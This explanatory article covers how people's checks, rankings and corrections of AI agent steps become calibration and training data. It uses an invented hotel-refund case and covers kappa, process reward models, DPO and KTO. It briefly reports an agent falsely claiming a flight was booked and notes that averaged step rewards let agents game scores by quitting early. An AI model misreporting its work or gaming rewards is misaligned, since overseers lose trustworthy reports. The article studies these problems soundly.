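# Human evaluation inside AI agent workflows: how people's checks, rankings and corrections become calibration and training data

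## What does human evaluation inside an agent's workflow consist of?

Human evaluation inside an agent's workflow is the checking, ranking and correcting that people do while an AI agent works for them, or just after it finishes. An agent here is a language model that pursues a task over several steps, using tools such as search, code or a database. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, says that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". This loop makes an agent's work harder to evaluate than a chatbot's single answer, which a person can judge by reading it. An agent may take thirty actions before anybody sees a result, and a mistake in the second can spoil everything after it.

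Companies that run agents keep these human judgments and reuse them, to improve the agent itself or the software that grades it.

### A refund request

Take an invented case. A customer cancels a hotel booking three days before arrival and writes to the travel company to ask for the money back. The company's agent goes to work:

1. It searches the help pages for the refund policy and finds the standard one: a full refund up to five days before arrival, half after that.
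2. It looks up the booking in the database. The customer paid €240, at a "flexible" rate.
3. It drafts a reply that offers €120.

Each numbered item is a step, one action or message by the agent. The trajectory is the full record of the customer's message, all three steps, the search and database results, and the final draft. Developers also call it a trace or a transcript, and Anthropic's guide to testing agents, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, treats the three words as synonyms.

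The draft is polite but wrong, because the agent never looked up the separate policy for flexible bookings, which gives the customer a full refund until the day before arrival.

A support worker opens the case before the reply goes out. She can validate steps by marking them pass or fail. For example, she passes the booking lookup and fails the policy search. Some software builds this check into the agent's run. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* describes a system in which the agent pauses before a sensitive tool call, and a person approves the call, edits it, or rejects it with a reason.

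She can also rank drafts. If the agent writes one that states the amount in its first line and another that puts two paragraphs of apology before it, she picks the first because it gets to the point. Ranking is quick and useful, but it only shows which draft is better. If both offer €120, the one she picks still short-changes the customer.

Or she can correct the draft, changing €120 to €240 and perhaps noting that flexible bookings follow a different policy. A correction takes longer than a verdict, but it includes the right answer. Databricks, a data-software company, records the two separately, according to its documentation *Collect feedback and build datasets*. "Feedback" assesses what the agent produced, while an "expectation" states what it should have produced. The €240 is an expectation, and the company running the agent can test every later version against it.

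If she does none of this and just sends the draft, that is feedback too. Feedback inferred from what people do, without asking them for a rating, is called implicit feedback. It is hard to interpret because a reviewer who read the draft carefully and one who rushed both press "send".

### Where the judgments go

One use of people's checks is to calibrate an automatic judge, a language model that grades the agent's work in place of a person. The company might have staff check a few hundred refund replies and use them as a calibration set, comparing the staff's verdicts with the judge's and adjusting the judge's instructions where they disagree.

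The worker's remark can also go into the agent's memory. The software saves it as a note and gives it to the agent when the next flexible booking comes up. The model itself doesn't change, and anyone who finds the note mistaken can delete it.

The judgments can also change the model's weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. The corrected reply becomes an example to imitate, or the two ranked drafts become a preference pair, two outputs for the same input with one marked as better. A change to the weights can affect every task the model does, and unlike a note, it can't simply be deleted.

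A single correction may follow all three routes or none of them. *Agent observability needs feedback to power learning* (Chase, 2026) adds that a correction can also change the "harness", which is everything built around the model, including prompts, tool descriptions and permission checks. A developer who sees the failed policy search might make the search tool ask for the rate type first. Chase's company, LangChain, sells software for storing such records and has an interest in presenting them as important, but the point about the harness holds regardless, and changing the harness is often the easiest repair.

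### What a stored judgment contains

For any of this to work, the verdict needs company. A useful record of the failed step might look like this:

| Field | Entry in the refund case |
| --- | --- |
| Input | The customer's message |
| Output | Draft reply offering €120 |
| Trajectory and step | Case 4471, step 1 (policy search) |
| Verdict | Fail |
| Reason | Flexible rate, so the standard policy does not apply |
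| Reviewer | Support worker 12 |
| Model version | The agent's March release |

Real feedback formats come close to this. *Feedback Concepts*, part of the documentation for MLflow, a tool for logging AI applications, describes a record with fields for the quality under review, the value, the reason, the time and the source. The source field records whether the feedback came from a person, an automatic judge or a piece of code, and identifies which one. Each record is linked to a trajectory, and the reviewer can also link it to a single step. Other details go in an open metadata field. For example, a sample record in Databricks' *Label during development* stores an automatic judge's model version there.

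The reviewer's identity can later show whether one reviewer rejects twice as many replies as the others. The model version matters because agents change while people are using them, and a failure seen in March may not occur in the May release.

The link to the trajectory is the most useful part of the record. If the record said only "draft, fail", the wrong amount would have at least three possible explanations: the agent used the wrong policy, misread the booking, or got the arithmetic wrong. Each calls for a different fix. Training on the verdict alone would penalize the whole run, including the correct booking lookup.

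The agent's final message can also be false. In an example from Anthropic, an agent reports a flight as booked when the airline's database holds no reservation. Sometimes the test's verdict is wrong. Claude Opus 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, failed a flight-booking test as written because it had found a loophole in the airline's policy that got the user a better result. Anthropic's staff therefore read transcripts regularly, and the company does not take scores at face value until someone has done so.

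Interpreting a log also depends on human judgment. Chase observes that a log of 40 steps looks like a success if the task got done, though perhaps it should have taken six. Users rarely supply that judgment. According to Anthropic, their explicit feedback is sparse, leans toward severe problems and seldom includes a reason.

### The training terms

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. Lambert (2025) illustrates it in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* with a thermostat that begins by switching the heater on and off at random. The thermostat gets a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise, and after many attempts it learns to turn the heater on when the room is cold. The reward is only a number, with no explanation of what went right.

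No instrument can measure the quality of a reply to a refund request, so developers train a second model, the reward model, on human judgments, usually comparisons between two outputs. The reward model predicts the score a person would give a new reply, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the first model so that its replies score higher. These predictions only approximate human judgment. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) found that when a model was optimized more and more strongly against the reward model, human readers judged its summaries to be getting worse past a certain point.

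Lambert notes that in the standard form of the method, one reward covers one whole response, and the response doesn't influence the next prompt. In an agent's workflow, however, the result of the policy search shapes everything the agent does afterwards, and a single reward at the end doesn't show which step led to it.

Supervised fine-tuning is simpler. The model trains on example outputs, such as the corrected €240 reply, until it tends to produce similar ones. Somebody has to write a good answer or correct a flawed one, whereas reinforcement learning can work with just a score.

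An automatic judge is a language model given grading instructions, such as to check whether a reply states the refund amount and whether that amount matches the policy. It can grade every reply the agent sends, which no support team could do. But it also makes mistakes, so Anthropic recommends calibrating such judges closely against human experts.

### From paid raters to people at work

Learning from human judgments is older than language models. Lambert traces it to TAMER, a system in which people scored an agent's actions one after another, and to work from 2017 in which people compared clips of an agent playing Atari games. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, from 2019, applied the method to text, using freelance labelers. The researchers later found that these labelers had often given high ratings to summaries the researchers themselves thought average. For its 2020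 summarization project, OpenAI therefore hired about 80 contractors, paid them by the hour, and had them choose the better of two summaries of the same Reddit post. A model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way beat one with 12 billion that had only imitated human summaries. The raters also liked long summaries, so the models drifted to the maximum length. All of these judgments were made offline, on summaries that nobody needed for anything else. ChatGPT's training in 2022 followed much the same method. Since then, the source of the judgments has changed, and the evaluator is now often someone with another job to do. The signals on Chase's list in 2026 arise during use, such as code that a programmer keeps or reverts and support tickets that a customer reopens. At Airbnb, support staff label an agent's output as they handle cases.

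### How far do two reviewers agree?

People who judge the same step often disagree, and anyone who means to train on their verdicts should know how often. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which the statistician Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960. Suppose reviewers A and B each check the same 100 steps:

| | B passes | B fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A passes** | 70 | 10 |
| **A fails** | 5 | 15 |

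They agree on 85 steps, so raw agreement is 0.85. Some of that would occur even if neither looked at the work. A passes 80% of steps and B passes 75%. If they handed out verdicts at those rates blindly, both would pass a step 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60 of the time and both would fail it 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05 of the time, which makes chance agreement 0.65. Kappa is the share of the remaining distance that the reviewers actually cover:

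$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}} = \frac{0.85 - 0.65}{1 - 0.65} \approx 0.57$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On a common scale, which the statisticians Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, 0.57 counts as "moderate". McHugh, in a 2012 article on the statistic for medical laboratories, finds that scale too lenient and regards anything below 0.60 as inadequate. McHugh also warns that kappa can understate how well trained reviewers agree, because its correction for chance assumes that they guess on every item, which they do not. McHugh therefore recommends reporting both percent agreement and kappa.

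That advice matters for agents because kappa drops sharply when nearly all items get the same verdict. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts agreed on 92.6% of labels but had a kappa of only 0.067, since almost everything they checked was correct. Two reviewers who each pass 96% of steps would agree about 92% of the time by chance. The paper therefore also reports an adjusted kappa of 0.85, which for two categories fixes chance agreement at one half. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of automatic judges in medicine, includes a study with a smaller gap, where raw agreement was 0.80 and kappa was 0.59 on the same data. Most of a competent agent's steps will pass, so a low kappa on its own does not prove that the reviewers are careless.

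Nor does a high one prove them right. Two support workers who both overlook the flexible rate agree perfectly about the €120.

The four counts in the table are more informative than either summary number. At least one of A and B marked 30 steps as failed, but both marked only 15 of those as failed. Half of the suspected mistakes are therefore in dispute, even though raw agreement is 85%. Mistakes are what a company would most want its agent to learn from.

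## How is a single step of an agent's work judged?

An agent can do most of a task correctly and still fail, or succeed despite several mistakes. In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured how often each happens. They ran five models on each of 200 tasks from four existing tests and had people label every step.

| Test | The agent's task | Wrong steps in successful runs | Correct steps in failed runs |
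| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA | Answer questions that draw on several Wikipedia articles | 14.0% | 25.5% |
| GAIA | Research harder questions on the web and in files | 12.4% | 27.1% |
| BFCL | Call software functions over several turns | 3.8% | 64.3% |
| τ²-Bench | Serve customers under a company's rules | 8.0% | 47.3% |

In the failed BFCL runs, nearly two-thirds of the steps were correct, but training on the final verdict alone would penalize them all. It would also reward every step in the successful HotpotQA runs, where one in seven was wrong.

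Step labels first became common in mathematics. PRM800K, a dataset that Lightman and colleagues released in 2023, holds human labels for about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to math problems. An agent's steps matter for their direct effects as well as for the final result because, unlike a wrong line in a math solution, emailing the wrong customer or deleting the wrong file often can't be undone.

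### Correct, neutral or wrong

Fan and colleagues use three labels:

- **+1** for a step that is correct and moves the task forward, such as calling the right tool or fixing an earlier mistake.
- **0** for a reasonable step that makes little difference, such as opening a valid web address that turns out to be down.
- **−1** for a wrong or harmful step, such as misreading a result, inventing evidence, or repeating a failed action without changing anything.

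The neutral label allows for exploration. An agent often can't know the column names in a data file until a query fails. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026) found that existing step-scoring models gave low scores to such failed attempts, even in runs that ended with the right answer. Selecting runs by those scores therefore discarded good ones.

There is also a rule for knock-on errors. Once the agent makes a mistake, every later step that depends on it gets −1 too, until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated. Here is the refund case again, now with six steps and with the booking lookup first:

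| Step | What the agent does | Label | Label if judged alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Looks up the booking: €240, "flexible" rate | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | Opens the help page on flexible bookings, which fails to load | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Searches again and settles on the standard policy | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | Works out half of €240 as €120 | −1 | +1 |
| 5 | Finds the card the customer paid with | +1 | +1 |
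| 6 | Drafts a reply offering €120 | −1 | +1 |

Step 4 gets −1 even though its arithmetic is right, because the agent had no reason to halve anything. Step 5 keeps its +1 because the refund goes to the same card under either policy. If the agent had reread the booking before drafting, found the right policy and offered €240, that repair and the draft would both get +1. Steps 3 and 4 would keep their −1, so this would be another successful run that contains wrong steps.

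Fan and colleagues also tell judging models to avoid hindsight and use only what the agent knew at the time. This changes the verdict on the search in the original three-step version. The agent hadn't yet seen the booking, so finding the standard policy was sensible. The first mistake is the draft, because by then the agent had seen the word "flexible" and ignored it. The support worker who marked the search as a failure was judging with hindsight. Her verdict would still help a developer who wants to improve the search tool, but training on it would penalize the agent for not using information it didn't yet have.

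People who agree about what went wrong can still assign the error to different step numbers. *AgentAtlas* (2026) defines the critical step as the agent's first decision that introduces an unrecoverable error. Models' answers were often one step off, perhaps because some identified the result that exposed the error instead of the decision that caused it.

### One mistake or three?

The knock-on rule gives the refund run three −1 labels for one mistake. The rule makes labeling more consistent and stops training from rewarding steps that only carry an error forward, but it also makes a run with an early mistake look much worse than a run with a late one.

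Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) chose the opposite rule in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*. Their automatic judge, built at Microsoft for agents that operate websites, scores each task on a list of separate criteria, and an early error must not lower the scores on later ones. The agent also doesn't lose process points for obstacles outside its control. If it finds the right product and then hits a login wall, it gets full marks for process, while a separate verdict records that the user didn't get the product. Under this method, the refund agent would lose points for choosing the wrong policy but keep those for its arithmetic.

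Which rule works better seems to depend on the judge. Fan and colleagues had models label eight attempts at each GAIA question and used the labels to pick one. When the models judged each step alone, without the knock-on rule, accuracy fell from 64.2% to 50.9% with DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking as judge and from 58.5% to 52.8% with Gemini-3-Flash-Preview. With DeepSeek-V3.2, a weaker judge, it rose from 49.1% to 52.8%. The researchers conclude that the knock-on rule helps when the judge can reliably follow a chain of errors. The evidence is thin, though, because the test probably had 53 questions (all the percentages match whole numbers out of 53), which makes the differences seven, three and two questions.

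For someone repairing an agent, the original mistake matters most. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *AgentEval*, built a system that looks for it:

1. The software works out which earlier steps each step depended on.
2. An automatic judge, GPT-4o, scores each step from 1 to 5, with the outputs of those earlier steps in view.
3. If a step scores too low and so did a step it depended on, the software marks the failure as inherited. Where several earlier steps scored too low, it picks the lowest.
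4. If a step scores too low and nothing it depended on did, the software marks it as a root cause.

If steps 3, 4 and 6 of the refund run all scored too low, the software would trace the draft back to the calculation and the calculation back to the policy search.

Across 450 test cases from three workflows, 63% of the failed steps had inherited their failure from an earlier step. The system identified the same root cause as human experts 72% of the time, compared with 38% when the same judge scored steps without information about dependencies. The experts agreed with each other 81% of the time, which left the system little room for improvement. Most of its wrong answers were one step away from the right one.

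Guo and colleagues also ran a four-month pilot with 18 engineers. The tracing showed that 23% of a customer-service agent's failures came from one bug, which cut off text when the agent retrieved a policy. Fixing it lowered the failure rate by eight percentage points. The main results come from one organization whose agents mostly work in a straight sequence. Root-cause accuracy dropped to 52% on outside coding tasks.

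### Did the step change the outcome?

Credit assignment means working out how much each step contributed to the final result. A label of −1 records an opinion that the step was wrong, but it doesn't show that a different step would have led to a better result.

To measure the effect of step 3, a developer could return the refund agent to the moment before that step, let it finish the task many times, and then do the same from the moment after the step. If half of the runs from before step 3 end in the right refund and only a tenth of the runs from after it do, the step made the right refund much less likely. Such reruns can also produce labels without human reviewers. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes Math-Shepherd, a system that labels each step of a math solution by its potential to lead to a correct answer. With agents, every rerun also repeats the tool calls. *Neglected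 Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) calls the method unreliable even on simple agent tasks and infeasible on long, complex ones.

He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, tried it on coding agents that had to find which files in a project needed changing. They made 1,901 reruns over 12.7 hours and estimated the effect of 190 steps. After they corrected for the number of tests, none of the effects was statistically significant. The variation in results between reruns depended mainly on the task and hardly at all on how far into the run the agent was. With about eight reruns from each point, the experiment could easily have missed modest effects. It therefore doesn't show that single steps never matter, but it does show that proving one did would take many reruns.

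The same researchers (He and colleagues) tested how hindsight affects an automatic judge. They asked it to find the step at fault in the same runs, with the later steps shown and with them hidden. Seeing the later steps moved its choice later in 59 of 70 runs, and the average shift was about half the length of the run. The researchers didn't test people, but a support worker who opens a finished case also sees how it ended.

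### How independent were the human labels?

Fan and colleagues collected 8,509 step labels on 1,000 trajectories. Their annotators had computer science degrees and at least a year's experience with language models, and had to pass a test first. Two annotators labeled each trajectory independently. They agreed on 89.1% of steps (kappa = 0.767) and resolved their disagreements by discussion.

The harder tasks had confused annotators in pilot studies, so the researchers provided official solutions and labels from three models: DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. They told the annotators to verify every step themselves. The annotators' final labels agreed with the models' only 66.9% to 72.1% of the time, which the researchers take as a sign of independent judgment.

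That rules out wholesale copying, but the models' suggestions could still have influenced annotators on the hard steps, where an unsure annotator is most likely to accept one. Both annotators also saw the same suggestions, so relying on them would have raised their agreement with each other.

The researchers therefore had a separate group relabel 100 of the trajectories without seeing the models' labels. This group agreed with the original labels on 84.06% of steps, so most of the labels don't depend on the suggestions. The remaining five-point gap might come from the suggestions or simply from using different people. Checking whether the original labels contained more +1s than the new ones would help separate these explanations, since models overuse +1.

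Rosset and colleagues found that an automatic judge's output does influence human reviewers. Their annotators judged each run first without the output and then with it. After seeing it, they changed 16.6% of their verdicts on whether the task had succeeded, nearly always from success to failure, because the output revealed a problem they had missed. This influence probably made the labels better. But the researchers could measure it only because they had collected the unaided verdicts first, which is good practice for anyone who shows reviewers a machine's opinion.

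### From step labels to a score

People can't label every step of a heavily used agent. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a set of 67,264 human labels on computer-use tasks, took more than 5,000 hours to label, or over four minutes per label. Developers therefore use a limited set of labels to train a process reward model, which scores each new step instead of only the final result. During training, the model receives the task, the run so far and the latest step, and learns to predict the label.

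Qiu and colleagues trained a model called DataPRM to score each step taken by agents that analyze data. It gives 1 for a correct step, 0.5 for an error the agent can recover from, and 0 for one it can't. Another language model wrote most of the labels for the more than 7,000 training examples. People checked 100 of these labels and agreed with 86%.

DataPRM can also run code to check a step, which helps it catch mistakes that produce no error message. In one case, an agent reported that it had drawn a 5.5-kilometer risk zone on a map. The code had run without an error and saved a picture, but the zone wasn't in it. An ordinary process reward model, which only read the text, marked the step as correct.

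To use step scores in training, a developer has to combine them into one number for the whole run, usually the sum or the mean. Qiu and colleagues take the mean and mix it with the verdict on the final result:

$$R = (1-\beta)\, r_{\text{outcome}} + \beta \cdot \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$$

Here $r_{\text{outcome}}$ is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it isn't, $r_t$ is the score of step $t$, and $T$ is the number of steps. The researchers set $\beta$ to 0.5, so the result and the steps count equally.

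On this scale, the six refund steps might score 1, 0.5, 0, 0, 1 and 0, a mean of about 0.42. The final answer is wrong, so the reward is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.42 = 0.21. A run that found the right policy at step 3 and made no further mistakes would get about 0.96. If only the final answer counted, the run with the wrong refund would get 0, the same as a run in which the agent did nothing useful. The step scores give it some credit for looking up the right booking.

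Summing step scores favors long runs when no step can score below zero. Averaging them lets an agent raise its reward by adding easy steps or by stopping before the hard ones. In the benchmark's data, Fan and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B, the smallest of their five agents, had the lowest success rate but a relatively high share of correct steps, because it tended to give up early on difficult tasks. Including the final result in the reward reduces the incentive to quit early.

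Qiu and colleagues report that agents trained with the combined reward scored 78.73% on DABench and 64.84% on TableBench, two tests of data analysis, and did better than agents trained on the final result alone.

### Picking the best of several attempts

Step scores are useful even without retraining. A developer can run the agent several times on the same task and keep the attempt with the best scores, a method called best-of-N.

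Fan and colleagues tried this with eight attempts at each GAIA question. The judging model first discarded attempts it predicted had failed, then used its step labels to choose among the rest. For all five judges, this was more accurate than using the predicted outcome alone. Accuracy rose from 56.6% to 64.2% with DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking and from 35.9% to 50.9% with Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking. But taking the most common of the eight answers, with no judge, gave 49.1%, and two of the five judges did no better. At least one attempt was right for 77.4% of questions, so even the best judge often failed to choose a correct answer when there was one.

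With a poor judge, more attempts can lower accuracy, because more wrong runs happen to score well. On DABStep, another data-analysis test, Qiu and colleagues found that a large process reward model built for mathematics picked correct runs 31.33% of the time from eight attempts but 29.11% from sixteen. DataPRM, a specially trained model with about one-eighteenth as many parameters, rose from 39.77% to 40.89%. Majority voting over sixteen attempts reached 38.00%, about three points below DataPRM.

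### How well do models judge steps?

The best of the 20 models that Fan and colleagues tested, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview in its thinking mode, matched the human label on 81.6% of steps. But the benchmark's statistics imply that roughly 63% of steps are correct, so a judge that gave every step +1 would score about 63%. Eight of the 20 models scored lower than that.

Finding the first mistake is harder. The same Gemini model located it, or correctly found none, in 65.8% of runs. On the longest quarter of trajectories, models' accuracy fell by a further 11 to 22 points. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), GPT-4o, an older model, read logs of several agents working together and named the responsible agent in 59.77% of cases, but the faulty step in only 6.90%.

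Fan and colleagues examined the errors of two judges and found that both gave +1 too often. Neutral steps caused the most trouble, and the judges often labeled them as correct. In training, a wrong step labeled +1 becomes an example to imitate.

*CUARewardBench* (2025), by Tencent's Youtu-Agent Team, tests judges on agents that operate ordinary desktop software through screenshots. Its annotators largely left out redundant steps, which they found hard to identify reliably and much less harmful than wrong ones. They labeled only key steps, meaning good actions that were not obvious and bad ones that looked reasonable. The 346 labels (182 good and 164 bad) include bad steps in successful runs and good steps in failed ones.

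These steps are difficult by design, and the models of 2025 did poorly on them. One of the strongest single judges was right 69.5% of the time when it labeled a step good and 64.2% of the time when it labeled a step bad. The team then combined three judge setups and accepted a verdict only if all three agreed. That raised the figures to 81.7% and 85.1% but left many steps without a verdict. The combined judge correctly identified only about 40 of the 164 bad steps. This may be acceptable for training data, since developers can generate more runs to replace the ones they leave out. A support team that wants to catch a wrong refund before it goes out would still have to check most of the steps itself.

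## How do rankings and approvals become rewards?

Reinforcement learning needs a numerical reward for each output, but a support worker who ranks three drafts gives only their order. Developers therefore split her ranking into pairs and look for rewards under which her choices would be likely.

Suppose the refund agent writes three drafts and she ranks them in this order:

- **A** offers €240 in its first line.
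- **B** offers €240 after two paragraphs of apology.
- **C** offers €120.

The ranking contains three preference pairs: A over B, A over C, and B over C. K drafts give K(K−1)/2 pairs, so four drafts give six pairs and nine give 36. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI collected rankings of four to nine outputs per prompt and trained on every pair, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

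Thirty-six pairs from one prompt are not independent judgments, so the reward model overfits to that prompt if developers scatter them through the training data. According to Lambert, the usual remedy is to keep the pairs together in one batch and average their losses. Because drafts are easier to produce than human labels, developers can also choose which pairs to show people. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) treats this choice mathematically.

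### From pairs to numbers

The standard link between choices and rewards is a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives the chance that a person prefers A to B as

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards of the two drafts and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

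| Gap in reward | Chance of preferring the higher-reward draft |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 88% |
| 3.0 | 95% |

If A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and −1, the worker should prefer A to B 73% of the time, B to C 88% of the time and A to C 95% of the time. The model therefore allows for people who change their minds or disagree. Only the gaps between rewards matter, so rewards of 102, 101 and 99 would predict the same percentages.

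A reward model is usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs one number. Its loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y_w$ is the draft the worker preferred, $y_l$ is the one she rejected, and $r_\phi$ is the score from the reward model, whose weights are $\phi$. The expression inside the logarithm is the probability the model assigned to the worker's choice. The loss is 0.31 if the model scores A 1.0 above B, 0.69 if it scores them equally, and 1.31 if it scores B 1.0 above A.

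### Training without a reward model

In the standard method, the reinforcement learning that follows includes a penalty for moving the agent's model too far from where it started. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. The derivation has four steps:

1. Reinforcement learning looks for the model $\pi$ with the highest average reward, minus $\beta$ times its distance from a frozen starting copy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The distance is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the output probabilities have moved.
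2. This problem has an exact solution. The best model multiplies the starting probability of each output by $e^{r/\beta}$ and divides by a constant $Z(x)$, so that the probabilities add up to 1.
3. Solving that equation for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$.
4. Nobody can calculate $Z(x)$ in practice, because it is a sum over every possible output. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same input, so $Z(x)$ cancels.

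Without $Z(x)$, the reward that a model implies for an output is

$$\hat r(y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with weights $\theta$, gives to output $y$. The loss for direct preference optimization (DPO) is the reward model's loss with these implied rewards in place of its scores:

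$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l)\big)$$

At the start, the model is identical to the frozen copy, so both implied rewards are zero and the loss is 0.69. With $\beta$ at 0.1, doubling the probability of draft A and halving that of draft C creates a reward gap of 0.14 and lowers the loss to 0.63. Updates are larger for pairs the model still ranks in the wrong order. In tests on models with up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as reinforcement learning.

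Training on preference pairs can work poorly for agents' tool calls. *Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists* (2025) describes pairs in which the right call and the wrong one sometimes differ by a single parameter. A payment call for €240 and one for €120 would form such a pair, as would many pairs made from a user's small edits. Raising the likelihood of one call and lowering that of the other then nearly cancel out. Because the loss depends only on the calls' relative likelihood, the right call can become less likely as long as the wrong one falls further.

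Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) also drops the frozen copy. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, fine-tuned a small model on preferred outputs only and found that the rejected ones became more likely too. They therefore added a penalty to the ordinary fine-tuning loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} - \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}(y_w \mid x)}{\text{odds}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

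The odds of an output are $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is its probability averaged over its length, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. One round of training teaches the model both to imitate the good draft and to avoid the bad one.

### Learning from single approvals

A busy support worker rarely ranks anything. She sees one draft and sends it or rejects it. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed a loss for this kind of feedback, borrowing from Kahneman and Tversky's theory that people judge gains and losses against a reference point. For each draft, KTO calculates a value $v$ and trains the model to raise it:

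$$v = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma\big(\beta(r - z_0)\big) & \text{if she approved the draft} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r)\big) & \text{if she rejected it} \end{cases}$$

Here $r$ is $\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$, the same log ratio as in DPO. The reference point $z_0$ replaces the second draft. It estimates how far the model has drifted overall from the frozen copy. A change that makes many kinds of outputs more likely also raises $z_0$ and gains little, so the model has to learn what distinguishes the approved drafts.

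The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ correct for an imbalance between the number of approvals, $n_D$, and the number of rejections, $n_U$. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend keeping $\lambda_D n_D / \lambda_U n_U$ between 1 and 1.5. With 900 approvals and 100 rejections, each rejection should weigh six to nine times as much as an approval. They suggest weighting rejections even more heavily where avoiding bad outputs matters more than producing good ones, which may well be true of refunds.

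KTO matched or beat DPO on models from 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. In one test, KTO used a single output per prompt, which meant 72% less data than DPO had. Its model beat the reference answers 63.1% of the time, compared with 60.0% for DPO's. The margins of error were nearly four points, so it is safer to treat the two methods as tied, which is still a good result for KTO given how much less data it used.

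These experiments used chat and reasoning tasks, and most of their approvals came from preference datasets. The researchers counted each preferred output as approved and every other output as rejected, an assumption they call naive. A worker who prefers B to C might approve both or neither.

### What each kind of feedback leaves out

A ranking can put a wrong draft first, as with the two €120 replies earlier, and DPO would then train the model to favor it. Bradley-Terry rewards don't show this error, because only the differences between them affect the predictions, and there is no zero point to separate right drafts from wrong ones.

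Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, supply one by letting people reject all the drafts. They fix the reward for rejection at zero, so the chance of choosing draft $i$ becomes

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{R_i}}{1 + \sum_j e^{R_j}}$$

where $R_i$ is the draft's reward and the 1 stands for rejection, since $e^0 = 1$. A positive reward now means that people would sooner accept the draft than reject everything. If all three drafts scored −2, the model would predict a 71% chance that the worker rejects the lot.

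The zero point matters most when software picks the best of many attempts. In Rho and Lee's film-review experiment, the ordinary method accepted more than twice as many unacceptable outputs when it chose from 32 attempts as when it made one. Using the new reward as a threshold cut these failures by 70%. For a support team, the equivalent is a "none of these" button, as long as the developers keep those answers. The earlier HelpSteer2-Preference dataset had a similar label, but its creators removed the examples with that label before training.

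An approval shows that a draft was acceptable, but not how good it was. Drafts A and B would both pass, so KTO would treat them alike.

Neither format records how much a difference matters. Correcting a refund by €120 counts as one win, and so does cutting an apology. A model that writes better apologies in two cases and gets the amount wrong in a third would win two comparisons out of three. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no training method that uses only such comparisons can always find the model people would most want. Bradley-Terry rewards don't solve this, because they base the size of a difference on how consistently people choose. Nearly everyone would pick a correctly spelled text over the same text with a spelling mistake, and safe medical advice over dangerous advice, so the two differences could come out about equally large.

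Whitfill and Slocum asked five labelers how much they would pay for each improvement and collected over 25,000 answers. The labelers estimated that this took 6–10% longer than making a plain choice. A model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices. This shows that the amounts are more than noise, although a model trained on amounts should be better at predicting them.

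A cheaper option is to ask for a grade. Meta's annotators chose among "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and "negligibly better / unsure", and *Llama 2* (2023) describes how the company used the answers as a margin $m$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l) - m\big)$$

With a margin of 1, a reward gap of 1.0 gives a loss of 0.69 instead of 0.31, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart. The margin improved accuracy on clearly different pairs. Meta dropped it for Llama 3 because, according to Lambert, the benefit shrank as the models and data grew. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) found that multiplying the loss by the strength of the preference worked better than a margin or no adjustment, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) uses the same method. Grades of preference strength are probably worth collecting, but how much they help depends on how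 the loss uses them.

### What does silence mean?

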